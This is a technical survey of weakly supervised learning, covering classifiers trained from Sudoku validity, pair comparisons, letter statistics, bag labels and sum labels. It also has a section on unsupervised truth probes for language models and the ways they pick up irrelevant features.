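p(c) proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²)

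so it is highest for the nearest prototype. A program lists all 288 valid boards in advance. For each training board, it keeps the 100 that best match these probabilities, gives the most probable ones the most weight, and averages them cell by cell. The network then trains on the averages as provisional digit labels.

The training set had 150 valid and 150 invalid boards, and the test set had 1,000 boards, half of them valid. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations.

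| Method | Digits | Boards |
|---|---|---|
| Softened grounding, repeated | 31.8% ± 16.0 | 75.8% ± 9.7 |
| Softened grounding, several candidate boards | 27.1% ± 20.3 | 74.5% ± 9.5 |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | 98.8% ± 0.3 | 91.2% ± 2.3 |
| Prototypes with listed boards (the new method) | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 89.8% ± 4.0 |

The digit accuracies in the first two rows are about what random naming would produce. The higher board accuracies more likely arose because the classifier told the shapes apart fairly well but gave them the wrong names than because of "structural pattern matching" in place of digit recognition, the explanation given by Galván-López and colleagues. The classifier reads each cell separately, so it can't see any pattern across the board. Half the boards are invalid, so if the classifier rejected nearly all of those, 75.8% board accuracy means it accepted about 52% of the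 valid ones. That corresponds to a matched accuracy of about 96% (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52).

The same calculation works for the other methods. A classifier that reads 98.6% of digits correctly reads all 16 correctly on 80% of boards. It therefore accepts about 80% of the valid boards and rejects nearly all the invalid ones. The average is 90%, almost exactly the result in the table.

The repeated runs of softened grounding made only 20 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 in the first phase of the original experiments. This probably explains much of the repeated runs' lower board accuracy, but longer training would not have corrected the names.

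Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Digit accuracy fell to 73.0% when the program kept only one candidate board instead of 100, and to 90.0% without the prototypes, although they describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change. An accuracy of 90% would be surprisingly high for a model without labelled images, since random naming would average about 25%. Training probably still provided some information about the digits' names, perhaps through another part of the loss that used the labelled images.

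### Same or different

An even simpler consistency label covers just two images and shows whether their digits match. Suppose the classifier gives the first image probabilities p_i and the second image probabilities q_i. The probability that both show the digit i is p_i × q_i. Adding up over the digits gives

P(same) = Σ p_i × q_i

P(different) = 1 − Σ p_i × q_i

and the loss is minus the logarithm of whichever probability matches the label. For example, suppose the network reads image A as a 3 with probability 0.8 and as a 5 with probability 0.2. It reads image B as a 3 (0.6), a 5 (0.1) or an 8 (0.3). Then P(same) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The table shows how each label would divide the credit.

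| | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, current probabilities | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Image B, current probabilities | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Credit for A and B if "same" | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Credit for A if "different" | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Credit for B if "different" | 24% | 16% | 60% |

A "same" label strengthens the reading that the two images share, which here is a 3. A "different" label lowers the probability of a 3, mostly for image B, where the network was less certain of it. Training needs both labels, because if every pair were labelled "same", the network could fit the data perfectly by assigning every image the same digit.

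When the training data includes both labels and all ten digits, any one-to-one assignment of names to digit shapes fits the data, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 possibilities. As with parity, small random differences at the start of training determine which shape gets which name.

A triplet comparison uses three images and shows whether the first is more similar to the second than to the third. If two digits can only be equal or unequal, the answer is "yes" when the first two match and the third doesn't:

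P(yes) = Σ p_i × q_i × (1 − r_i)

Here r_i are the probabilities for the third image. Only 9% of random triplets get a "yes" (0.1 × 0.9). In most of the others, all three digits differ, so a "no" gives little information.

Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from triplets is "at most consistent up to a permutation", meaning that even unlimited data can't determine the classes' names. The words "at most" matter because the labels can leave even more undetermined. In their example, the images contain no clue to which of three classes they belong to, so the correct probabilities for every image are 1/3 − w, 1/3 and 1/3 + w. The chance of a "yes" is then 2/9 whatever the value of w, so the labels don't even reveal how common each class is. MNIST is far from this case, because almost every image clearly shows one digit. For clear images, P(same) can reach 1 only if the network puts all its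 probability for both images on a single shared class. A perfect fit therefore requires the network to sort the images into the right groups.

In *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023) repeated these experiments and added a method that uses the credit as weights on an ordinary classification loss. Both papers measured matched accuracy. They used some labelled images and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of matching two lists, to find the best naming. The table gives the MNIST results in per cent.

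| Training signal | Zhang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (clustering by pixels) | 52.3 | – |
| Pairs, likelihood | 98.84 | 98.87 |
| Pairs, credit as weights | – | 98.99 |
| Triplets, likelihood | 94.94 | 98.92 |
| Triplets, credit as weights | – | 99.06 |
| Digit labels | 99.04 | – |

Pairs are therefore almost as good as digit labels for learning to tell the shapes apart. Wei and colleagues show that with the usual loss, their method also maximises the likelihood, so the two methods should give similar results.

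Zhang and colleagues used 180,000 triplets and Wei and colleagues only 120,000, so the lower triplet score in the first column more likely comes from the network or its training than from a limit on what can be learned from triplets. The gap is even larger for the triplet loss, an older method that learns distances between images and then clusters the images. It reached 22.8% in the first paper and 97.4% in the second. Zhang and colleagues blamed its poor result on a shortage of usable triplets, but that can't be the whole explanation.

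A small change to the question would determine the names too. Suppose the label, still with only two values, shows whether the first digit is larger than the second. Any relabelling that fits must keep all ten digits in order, and since there are only ten names, each digit must keep its own. This depends on the limited range. For quantities that can take any value, Zhang and colleagues show that comparisons determine them only up to an added constant, because adding the same amount to all of them preserves their order.

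### Using letter statistics to restore the names

A network can also learn to name symbols from statistics on how often they occur and in what order. MNIST experiments usually draw digits at random and about equally often, so these statistics don't help distinguish one digit from another, but they do help distinguish letters in written language. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) trained a network to name handwritten letters from unlabelled images, using only statistics about English.

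The network received about two million images that spelled out text from English Wikipedia, without spaces or punctuation. The images came from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters and mixes capitals and small letters. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the network couldn't rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. It had one hidden layer and about 50,000 parameters.

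The network also had a fixed table of letter pairs. Write B(y | x) for the probability that the letter y comes straight after x. For example, the table gives about 14% for an h after a t. If the network gives the previous image probabilities e_prev(x), the table predicts the next letter:

d(y) = Σ e_prev(x) × B(y | x), over all letters x

The network also reads the next image directly, which gives probabilities e(y). Training makes the two agree. The sum of d(j) × e(j) over all letters j would be the probability that they match, as in the formula for pairs of digits, but the loss includes a correction:

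L = −average of log Σ dᵢ(j) × eᵢ(j) / E(j)

The average is over the images i in the batch, the sum is over the letters j, and E(j) is the total probability that the network gives to j across the batch. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance of drawing image i in two steps. We first draw a letter from the table's prediction for image i, then draw an image from the batch, weighting each image by the probability that the network gives that letter for that image.

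Suppose a batch has 1,000 images, 30 of which show a u, and one of these follows a q. After a q, the table predicts a u almost with certainty. If the network reads every u correctly, it finds the right image about once in 30 tries. If it ignores the images and gives them all the same probabilities, its chance is one in 1,000. The correction therefore prevents the network from giving the same answer for every image.

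Single-letter frequencies are not enough. In the Wikipedia text, h and l are almost equally common, at about 3.67% each, so exchanging them barely changes the frequencies. The table of pairs prevents this exchange because h follows t far more often than l does. A network can also match the frequencies perfectly without grouping images by letter, by giving the frequency table as its output for every image. Adding a term to prevent this didn't help much.

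| Training signal | Letters named correctly | Target word detected |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, loss above | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Letter pairs, simpler loss | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| Single letters, loss above added | 4.5% | 64.1% |
| Single letters, frequencies only | 4.4% | 69.1% |
| Guessing | 3.8% | 50% |

The same small network reached 82.3% when trained with labels, so training without them barely lowered its accuracy. Clustering the images first and naming the letters afterwards would not have worked as well, because grouping the images by pixels gave a matched accuracy of only 29%. That is too many errors to decode the groups like a cipher.

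The target was the nonsense word "fnord", and the test contained 10,000 examples of it and 10,000 other five-letter sequences. With 82% accuracy per letter, a network would read all five letters correctly only about 37% of the time. Detecting the word is easier than reading every letter correctly because the program adds up the evidence from all five, and most other sequences differ from "fnord" in several places. The program was also given the share of test sequences that were the target, and it set its threshold to match. Across 2,000 other target words, average accuracy was 99.1%.

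Results were weaker when Pickett and colleagues replaced the letters with small colour photographs, such as apples for a and beds for f. The network named less than a quarter of the photographs correctly, compared with 33% when it had labels, but it still detected "fnord" with 85% accuracy.

Training runs started at a loss of about 0.4, and most got stuck near −0.2, while the correct solution has a loss of about −0.7. The researchers therefore trained 64 networks from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. This works because the wrong solutions fit the statistics less well than the right one. It would not work with valid boards or matching pairs, where every naming has the same loss.

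Pickett and colleagues use "alignment" to mean giving a learning system built-in responses to particular concepts when its designers don't know how those concepts will appear in its inputs. Their example is a hand-raised beaver that built a "dam" from household objects, although nobody had taught it to. They suggest that a robot might have a built-in drive to pick up rubbish, whatever sensors it has. They consider their experiment a proof of concept that designers can specify an abstract pattern in advance and a newly trained network can learn to detect the pattern from how its parts relate to each other.

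The experiment is still very different from the robot case, because it tests detection but not action, and its designers knew the complete alphabet. Both the table and the training text came from Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the statistics change. Pickett and colleagues note that a similar table for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries.

### Probes trained only for consistency

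A similar problem affects attempts to find out what a language model treats as true. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, trains one without any labels for which statements are true. It gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". If the probe gives these versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, the loss is

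L = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes the lower one towards 0. Exchanging "true" and "false" for every question leaves a perfect score unchanged, as in the XOR example. The loss is also zero if a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with any given yes/no property and the reverse for the rest, even if the property has nothing to do with truth. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ such patterns, and only the limits of the probe and the way the model stores information favour one over another. Labels for matching digits at least force images of the same digit into one group.

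Researchers at Google DeepMind proved this in 2023 and tested it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "banana" to half the questions and "shed" to the other half. The resulting probes often detected which word was present instead of which answer was right. When the text included another person's opinion, the probes could learn to predict that opinion.

A critic objected to this result, saying that a probe for "banana" would give the same output for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, so its loss should be high. The researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the two words, equivalent to XOR. It gave 1 for "banana" with "yes" and for "shed" with "no", and 0 otherwise. This combination has a low loss, and combining the probe's outputs for the two versions gives a detector for "banana". A probe for truth has to learn the same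 kind of combination, since it must give 1 for a true statement with "yes" and a false one with "no".

The critic then questioned whether such a simple probe could learn this, since it can only do so if the model stores the XOR of the two features separately. The critic thought it would be shocking if models generally did that. The researchers said they had seen it in their own plots of the activations, but could only speculate about how common it is. The proof doesn't depend on this, since it shows only that misleading probes with a low loss exist. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds them.

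In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others on two Llama 3.1 models, which are well behind the best models of 2026. Most methods found the most prominent feature in the data, even when the prompt clearly asked for another one. On statements about politics, for example, they tended to pick up political leaning instead of truth. One method repeatedly put the model's own earlier answers into the prompt as examples. When the data mixed maths problems with political opinions, this method ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

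Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

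## Bags of digits labelled by what they contain

Some labels name a digit without showing which image it belongs to, whereas labels for matching pairs and triplets only compare images. In multiple-instance learning, the learner gets a set of images, called a bag, which is positive if at least one image has a certain property, such as being a 9. Learning which molecular shapes work as drugs is a problem of this kind. In learning from label proportions, the label gives the proportion of each digit in the bag.

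### Bags that contain a 9

If p_k is the network's probability that image k is a 9, and the images are independent, then

P(negative) = Π (1 − p_k)

P(positive) = 1 − Π (1 − p_k)

A negative label is much more informative than a positive one, because it means that none of the images is a 9. In a random bag of ten digits, a positive label raises the chance that a given image is a 9 from 10% to 15%, and in a bag of 100 it hardly changes the chance.

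With enough varied bags, the labels determine which images are 9s. Negative bags prevent the classifier from reading any other digit as a 9, and positive bags with a single 9 require it to recognise that 9. But the labels don't distinguish the other nine digits from each other. A classifier with ten digit names could assign the nine remaining names to those digits in 9⁹ ways, or about 387 million, and still fit every label, so these experiments normally use a yes/no classifier.

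### Attention pooling and MNIST-bags

The formulas above build in the rule that one 9 is enough. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, let the network learn how to combine the images instead. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers h_k, takes a weighted average of these lists, and classifies the average:

z = Σ a_k h_k

a_k = exp(w · tanh(V h_k)) / Σ exp(w · tanh(V h_j)), with the sum over all images j in the bag

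In this method, called attention pooling, training sets the numbers in V and w. The weights a_k are positive and add up to 1. For example, if the exponents for three images are 3, 0 and 0, the first image gets 91% of the weight, so z describes almost nothing else.

Ilse and colleagues tested it on MNIST-bags, where a bag is positive if it contains a 9. They chose 9 because it is easy to confuse with 4 and 7. Bags averaged 10, 50 or 100 images. Only about 27 in a million random bags of 100 would contain no 9, so the researchers must have constructed the negative bags deliberately.

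The table shows AUC for bags of about ten images. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive bag a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training bags | 50 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest image score | 0.553 | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Average image score | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| Attention pooling | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.986 |

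Attention pooling helped most when there were few bags. A model that uses only the highest score trains on one image per bag, and early in training that image is often the wrong one. Averaging the scores works badly even with 500 bags, probably because a single 9 in a bag of ten can change the average by at most a tenth.

With 50 training bags, the AUC for attention pooling rose from 0.768 for bags of ten to 0.996 for bags of 100. Ilse and colleagues explain that larger bags make this task easier because every image in a negative bag is a known negative. But 50 bags of 100 also contain ten times as many images as 50 bags of ten. When each training set had about 5,000 images, the AUC was 0.986 for bags of ten, 0.982 for bags of 50 and 0.996 for bags of 100. The test bags grew along with the training bags, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable.

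All these scores are for whole bags. Ilse and colleagues also showed examples of the attention weights, including a bag of 13 images in which the weights picked out every 9. This is encouraging, but an image's weight doesn't directly tell us which digit it shows, because the weights add up to 1 even when the bag contains no 9, and the weight is split when it contains two.

Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, tested methods on both bags of MNIST images and the single images in them. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.95 on bags but only 0.73 on images. TransMIL, a transformer in which the images in a bag can influence each other's features, had 0.96 on bags and 0.54 on images, barely better than guessing. The best method on images was conjunctive pooling, which scores each image from its own features and then takes a weighted average of the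 scores. Its AUC was 0.95 on both, but its F1 score was lower on images (0.64) than on bags (0.79).

### Learning from what is missing

Suppose every negative training bag contains a 0 and no positive bag does. A model can then get every label right by checking that there is no 0, without learning anything about 9s. This rule contradicts the definition of the task, in which a bag is positive only because of something it contains. But a network that learns its own way of combining images can still learn the rule, because the definition isn't built into it.

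Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built three "algorithmic unit tests" for such mistakes. The items are random lists of 16 numbers instead of digits. In the first test, positive bags contain one to four signal items, and all bags can contain background items. Each negative training bag also contains a decoy whose values are all close to −10, which makes it much easier to spot than the signal. In the test data, the decoy appears in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a model that has learned the intended rule, but one that relies on the decoy being absent labels the bags the wrong way round.

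Four of the five popular models tested had an AUC of 1.000 in training but 0.000 in the test. One of these four used Ilse and colleagues' pooling layer. The fifth model never learned the training data. Two less widely used models, mi-Net and CausalMIL, passed the test.

In the second test, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of signal, and the decoy is present again. The third test also requires both kinds but has no decoy. Its negative bags contain one or two signals of a single kind during training and 35 to 40 at test time, which reveals models that count signals without distinguishing the kinds.

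A later model from *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) passed all three tests. The table gives the training AUC, then the test AUC.

| Model | One signal, decoy | Two signals, decoy | Two signals, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.000 | 0.744 → 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.745 → 0.500 | 0.752 → 0.602 |
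| Ilse and colleagues' pooling | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.949 → 0.000 | 0.998 → 1.000 |
| Dhrubo and colleagues | 0.995 → 0.987 | 0.950 → 0.873 | 0.978 → 0.915 |

mi-Net passes the first test because it uses the highest item score, so adding an item can never make a bag less positive. Background items occur in negative bags and must therefore have low scores, whether or not a decoy is present. Attention pooling has no such protection. It can treat background items as positive and give nearly all the weight to the decoy when there is one, which makes the bag negative.

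Jang and Kwon offer their theory to explain these results, but the theory is about whether a model can learn to score single items. Conjunctive pooling did best at scoring single items, but it could fail the first test in the same way as attention pooling, because a decoy with a very low score and a large weight would pull down the average.

Dhrubo and colleagues blame the failures on an unconstrained layer after the pooling step. Their model compares the items in a bag with several learned "concepts". According to their text, it finds the best-matching item for each concept and then takes the lowest of these matches, so adding an item can't lower the score. Their printed algorithm instead takes the minimum over the items, which would let a harmless item turn a positive bag negative. This is presumably a slip in the algorithm.

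Raff and Holt stress that passing a test doesn't prove a model is valid. The pooling layer that failed the first test passed the second, although the decoy was the same. An older method that ignores the definition by design also passed the first test, with an AUC of 0.998. Failing a test also doesn't show that a model uses a forbidden rule on other data. In MNIST-bags, for instance, each of the other nine digits appears in both positive and negative bags, so there is no obvious decoy to learn from.

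The risk is greater when somebody can add items on purpose. Raff and Holt give the example of malware, where an attacker adds harmless content to a malicious file to evade detection. In medical imaging it is harder to tell how much the restriction matters. An unrestricted model had a higher AUC than Dhrubo and colleagues' restricted model on four of six medical datasets. Dhrubo and colleagues suspect that unrestricted models use signals the task forbids, but ordinary test scores can't show whether they do.

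The definition also leaves out how items are arranged, which can matter in a scan made of slices. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, made artificial bags in which three neighbouring items carry a weak signal, and calculated the best possible AUC. Even with 10,000 training bags, attention pooling stayed at least 0.04 below it, as expected for a method that ignores order. TransMIL can use the order but stayed at least 0.03 below. It came close to the best possible score when the researchers set its parameters by hand, so the problem here was mainly in training.

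### Matching the proportions

With label proportions, a simple loss compares the network's average prediction for a bag with the given shares. For a bag of m images in which the digit j has the share π_j,

p̄(j) = (1/m) Σ p_i(j), summed over the images i

L = −Σ π_j log p̄(j), summed over the digits j

The loss is lowest when the average prediction for each digit equals that digit's share in the label, but this can happen even if the network reads every image wrongly. Suppose a bag contains two 3s, a 5 and an 8, so the label is 50% 3s, 25% 5s and 25% 8s. The network would match this label if it read one 3 as a 5, the other 3 as an 8, and both the 5 and the 8 as 3s.

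| True digit | Correct | Wrong | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 50% 3, 25% 5, 25% 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 50% 3, 25% 5, 25% 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% 3, 25% 5, 25% 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 50% 3, 25% 5, 25% 8 |

All three sets of readings have the right averages and the same loss, 1.04, which is the minimum for this bag.

The marginal likelihood loss excludes the blurred readings. It adds up the probabilities of all 12 ways of assigning two 3s, a 5 and an 8 to the four images. The blurred readings have a likelihood of only 0.19, while the correct and the wrong readings both have a likelihood of 1. This bag alone still can't distinguish the correct readings from the wrong ones.

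Other bags can, because a shared classifier reads an image the same way wherever it appears. Suppose two bags are identical except that one contains an image x of a 5 where the other contains an image y of an 8. If the average predictions match the labels in both bags, subtracting one average from the other removes all the shared images and leaves

p_x(5) − p_y(5) = 1

Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so p_x(5) must be 1 and p_y(5) must be 0. The same subtraction for the digit 8 shows that the network reads y correctly too. Random bags rarely overlap this neatly, but images of the same digit look alike, so comparing many bags has much the same effect.

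This requires the proportions to vary. If every bag contained as many 5s as 8s, the network could swap the two labels without changing the loss. If every bag contained each digit exactly once, the labels would give no information about any image, and any assignment of digit names would fit.

The likelihood can take a lot of computation. Twenty images with two of each digit have about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, although a program that tracks how many of each digit it has used needs at most 59,049 cases at a time. Oldenhof, Moreau and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Knowledge Transfer with Probabilistic Logical Reasoning for Object Detection*, face the same problem when they train a network to find objects in images from counts of each type. A chemical formula, for example, gives the number of atoms of each element in a drawing of a molecule but not their positions. Their version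 that needs less computation keeps a single arrangement, which they find with the Hungarian algorithm. They describe this arrangement as the most probable one, but their formula adds the probabilities of the individual readings instead of multiplying them, so it can pick a different arrangement.

### Why larger bags teach less per image

Wei and colleagues trained on 30,000 bags of six MNIST images, with each bag labelled by the proportion of each digit in it. Their method, the likelihood and a third method all reached a digit accuracy between 98.95% and 98.99%, about the same as training with digit labels.

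Reusing images made this easier by giving the network much more information about each one. The bags were filled by 180,000 draws from 45,000 training images, so each image appeared in about four bags on average, alongside different images. Its digit must be on the label of every bag it appeared in. By a rough calculation, comparing the labels left only one possible digit for about three quarters of the images that appeared in exactly four bags.

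The table shows how the information in a label depends on bag size when all ten digits are equally common. The second column gives the information per image in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The other two columns show how the marginal likelihood loss divides the credit for an image, on average, when the network starts by giving every digit equal probability.

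| Images per bag | Bits per image | Credit for the right digit | Credit for each wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 55% | 5% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 19% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 10.9% | 9.9% |

At this point, every image in a bag gets the same credit for a digit, equal to that digit's share of the bag. An image of a 3 adds 1/m to the share of 3s, and about a tenth of the other images are also 3s. The average credit for the right digit is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/m, which is 0.9/m more than the starting probability. But the number of 3s among the other images varies by chance, which typically changes the share by 0.3 × √(m − 1)/m. The right digit's advantage is therefore 3/√(m − 1) times the size of this variation.

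To average out the noise equally well at the start, the network needs a number of images proportional to m − 1, so bags of 100 need about 20 times as many images as bags of six.

As the network improves, it can use its readings of the other images in a bag to work out the last one. If it knows five digits in a bag of six, it can work out the sixth from the proportions. This also becomes harder in large bags. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly has a 95% chance of reading all five other images correctly in a bag of six, but only a 37% chance of reading all 99 others correctly in a bag of 100.

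## Images and answers with no rule supplied

Most of the models described so far had the rule built in, such as an adding program or the rules of Sudoku. A model given only images and answers has to learn both which digit each image shows and how the digits combine, as SATNet did with Sudoku.

Suppose a shared classifier gives every digit a name, and a learned table turns each pair of names into an answer. If the table gets every sum right, no two digits can have the same name. For example, a pair of 3s has the label 6 and a pair of 5s has the label 10, so 3s and 5s need different names. But as in the MNIST mapping test, the table can undo any renaming. Sums without a rule therefore determine which images belong together but not what to call them. The correct names are easy to recover afterwards by giving the model the same image twice and halving its answer.

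All this assumes that the model reads each image separately, which many networks don't do.

### Networks that see both images at once

An ordinary network can take both images as a single picture and output the sum of the two digits, as DeepProbLog's main baseline did. It could learn the sum for each of the hundred digit pairs separately, without any part of it representing the left or the right digit. It could then do very well on pairs it had seen in training, but it would have no way to work out the sum of a new pair.

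In *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019) trained a network to add two digits shown in a picture. They used 90 of the hundred ordered digit pairs for training and the other ten for testing, with 1,000 pictures of each pair. The network output a single number, which they rounded to the nearest whole number. Over ten different splits, it got an average of 70.9% of the new sums right, ranging from 43% to 92%. They conclude that the network probably learned to recognise digits first and then to add them.

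The results support this only in part. If the network's output were one number for the left image plus another for the right, fitting the 90 training pairs would almost always make it right on the other ten too. New handwriting would then cause errors in only about 2% of sums, far fewer than the 29% observed. In the worst split, 91% of the predictions were less than 1 away from the true sum, but more than half were too far off to round correctly. The network had apparently learned something close to addition that didn't fully carry over to new pairs. The test was also easier than it looks, because when a test pair had two different digits, the same two appeared in training in the opposite order about nine times out of ten.

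Linear probes, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), are a more direct way to test what a network represents. A researcher records the activations of one layer of a trained network and trains a linear classifier to predict something from them, such as the left digit. Bloice and colleagues did not probe their network, so it is unclear whether any of its layers represented the two digits.

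Probe results on such a network would need two baselines. A linear classifier identifies about 88% of MNIST digits from the raw pixels, so a similar score in an early layer would not show that the network had learned about digits. Someone who knew only the sum could guess the left digit correctly 19% of the time, almost twice as often as by chance, so a score slightly above chance in a late layer might reflect only the sum.

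Studies of models that receive digits as symbols have run into both problems. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that remainders modulo 8 formed distinct clusters both in a trained network and in one with random weights. The paper recommends comparing every probe's results with those from a random network and from the input itself. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) decoded 89% of the quantities it tested in three language models doing arithmetic, but the directions that encoded different quantities overlapped heavily. The paper attributes this partly to related quantities depending on the same digits.

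### Adding codes in Deep Sets

A network can also process each image separately without having the rule built in. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)), with the sum over all images x in the set X

An encoder φ turns each image into a code, the model adds the codes, and a second network ρ turns the total into an answer. Zaheer and colleagues prove that, for items from a countable collection, this form can express any function of a set that ignores order. The model is therefore not limited to computing sums, although adding the codes suits that task.

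The codes need not equal the digits. If φ gives a 3 the code 0.6 and a 5 the code 1.0, the total is 1.6, and ρ can multiply it by 5 to get 8. Any other scale works too, including a negative one, as long as ρ reverses it.

If ρ is flexible enough, the codes don't have to be evenly spaced. The encoder could give the digits 0 to 9 the codes 1, 11, 121 and so on, each 11 times the one before. For up to ten images, the total would record how often each digit occurs, and ρ could learn which sum goes with each total. But this would fail on larger sets, whose totals never occurred in training. With evenly spaced codes, ρ only has to multiply by a constant, which works for any number of images. Testing on larger sets therefore helps to show which kind of code the model has learned.

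Zaheer and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 sets of at most ten images, each set labelled with its sum, and tested it on sets of up to 50. At 50 images, the model got about 60% of sums exactly right. A model that misreads 1% of digits, about the best error rate for single images in their dataset, would be expected to do about as well (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The codes must have been very close to evenly spaced, because a consistent error of just 0.01 per image would add up to 0.5 over 50 images, enough to make rounding unreliable. Two recurrent networks, which read the images one after another, did much worse on long sets. However, if some training sets contained only one image, their labels were ordinary digit labels.

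An earlier paper, *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016), shows when it helps for a model to ignore the order of the images. With sets of three digits, a network that received the images side by side eventually did well too. There are only 1,000 ordered triples, and most of them appeared among the 10,000 training sets. With six digits there are a million possible sequences, and the side-by-side approach no longer worked well, while a model with a layer that ignored order got more than 80% of the sums right.

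### Neural arithmetic units

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, restricted the learned part of the model so that it favours simple arithmetic. Their neural accumulator (NAC) is a linear layer whose weights are

W = tanh(A) × σ(B)

Here A and B are freely adjustable numbers, tanh lies between −1 and 1, and σ lies between 0 and 1. Weights therefore settle easily near −1, 0 or 1, so the layer subtracts, ignores or adds each input but can't enlarge it. If each image supplies a single number with a weight of 1, that number must be the digit itself, so its scale is no longer a free choice as it was in Deep Sets. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) adds a second path for multiplication and division, and a gate that chooses between the paths.

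Trask and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of ten MNIST images labelled with their sum. They tested the networks on series of 10, 100 and 1,000 images, and estimated digit accuracy from single images. The table gives their results for four networks and the calculated score for always answering 45, the average sum of ten digits. LSTM and GRU are standard recurrent networks.

| Network | Single digits right | Average error, 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
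|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0% | 14.8 | 801 | 8,812 |
| GRU | 0.0% | 1.75 | 771 | 8,775 |
| NAC | 97.6% | 1.42 | 7.9 | 57 |
| NALU | 77.7% | 5.11 | 26.8 | 249 |
| Always 45 | 0.0% | 7.2 | 405 | 4,455 |

All three of the LSTM's errors are almost exactly twice the errors from always answering 45. The LSTM had probably learned nothing from the images, and the published errors may be double their true size, which would not affect the ranking.

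The GRU was nearly as good as the NAC on ten images but got no single digits right. Its training never included a series of only one image, so it may still have recognised the digits well but combined them in a way that worked only for ten.

The NALU did worse than the simpler NAC, even though both can add. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) offers a likely reason. Addition and multiplication units learn at very different rates, and the paper finds that a gate can't consistently learn to choose between them. It therefore proposes a separate unit for each operation. These units reach a solution more reliably, but a researcher has to decide in advance which operation the model needs. According to *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (2022), the multiplication unit's weights should end up at 1 for inputs to multiply and 0 for inputs to ignore.

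### Learning a written rule and the digits together

Some systems search for the rule as an explicit program. Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, show why this is difficult, using an example with three images and the answer 6. If the network reads the images as 1, 2 and 3, the rule could be either addition or multiplication. If it misreads them as 2, 2 and 3, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also fits. A wrong reading can therefore support a wrong rule, which then produces more wrong labels.

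Their system, MetaAbd, extends abductive learning by repeating four steps:

1. It proposes a program, with a preference for short ones. Doubling a program's length divides its prior probability by four.
2. It works out which digits would give the right answers under that program.
3. It chooses the program and digits with the highest combined score, based on the program's prior probability and the network's probabilities for the digits.
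4. The network trains on the chosen digits.

The program MetaAbd found for sums has two lines. If the list contains one number, that number is the answer. Otherwise, the program replaces the first two numbers with their sum and starts again. MetaAbd's vocabulary already included adding, multiplying, testing for equality and handling lists, so it didn't have to learn addition itself.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2023) presents NSIL, a system that alternates between training the network and learning the rule. It starts with a short program that can produce every answer in the training data. The network trains for one pass using this program and the marginal likelihood loss. NSIL then checks where the program and network fail, searches for a better program, and repeats.

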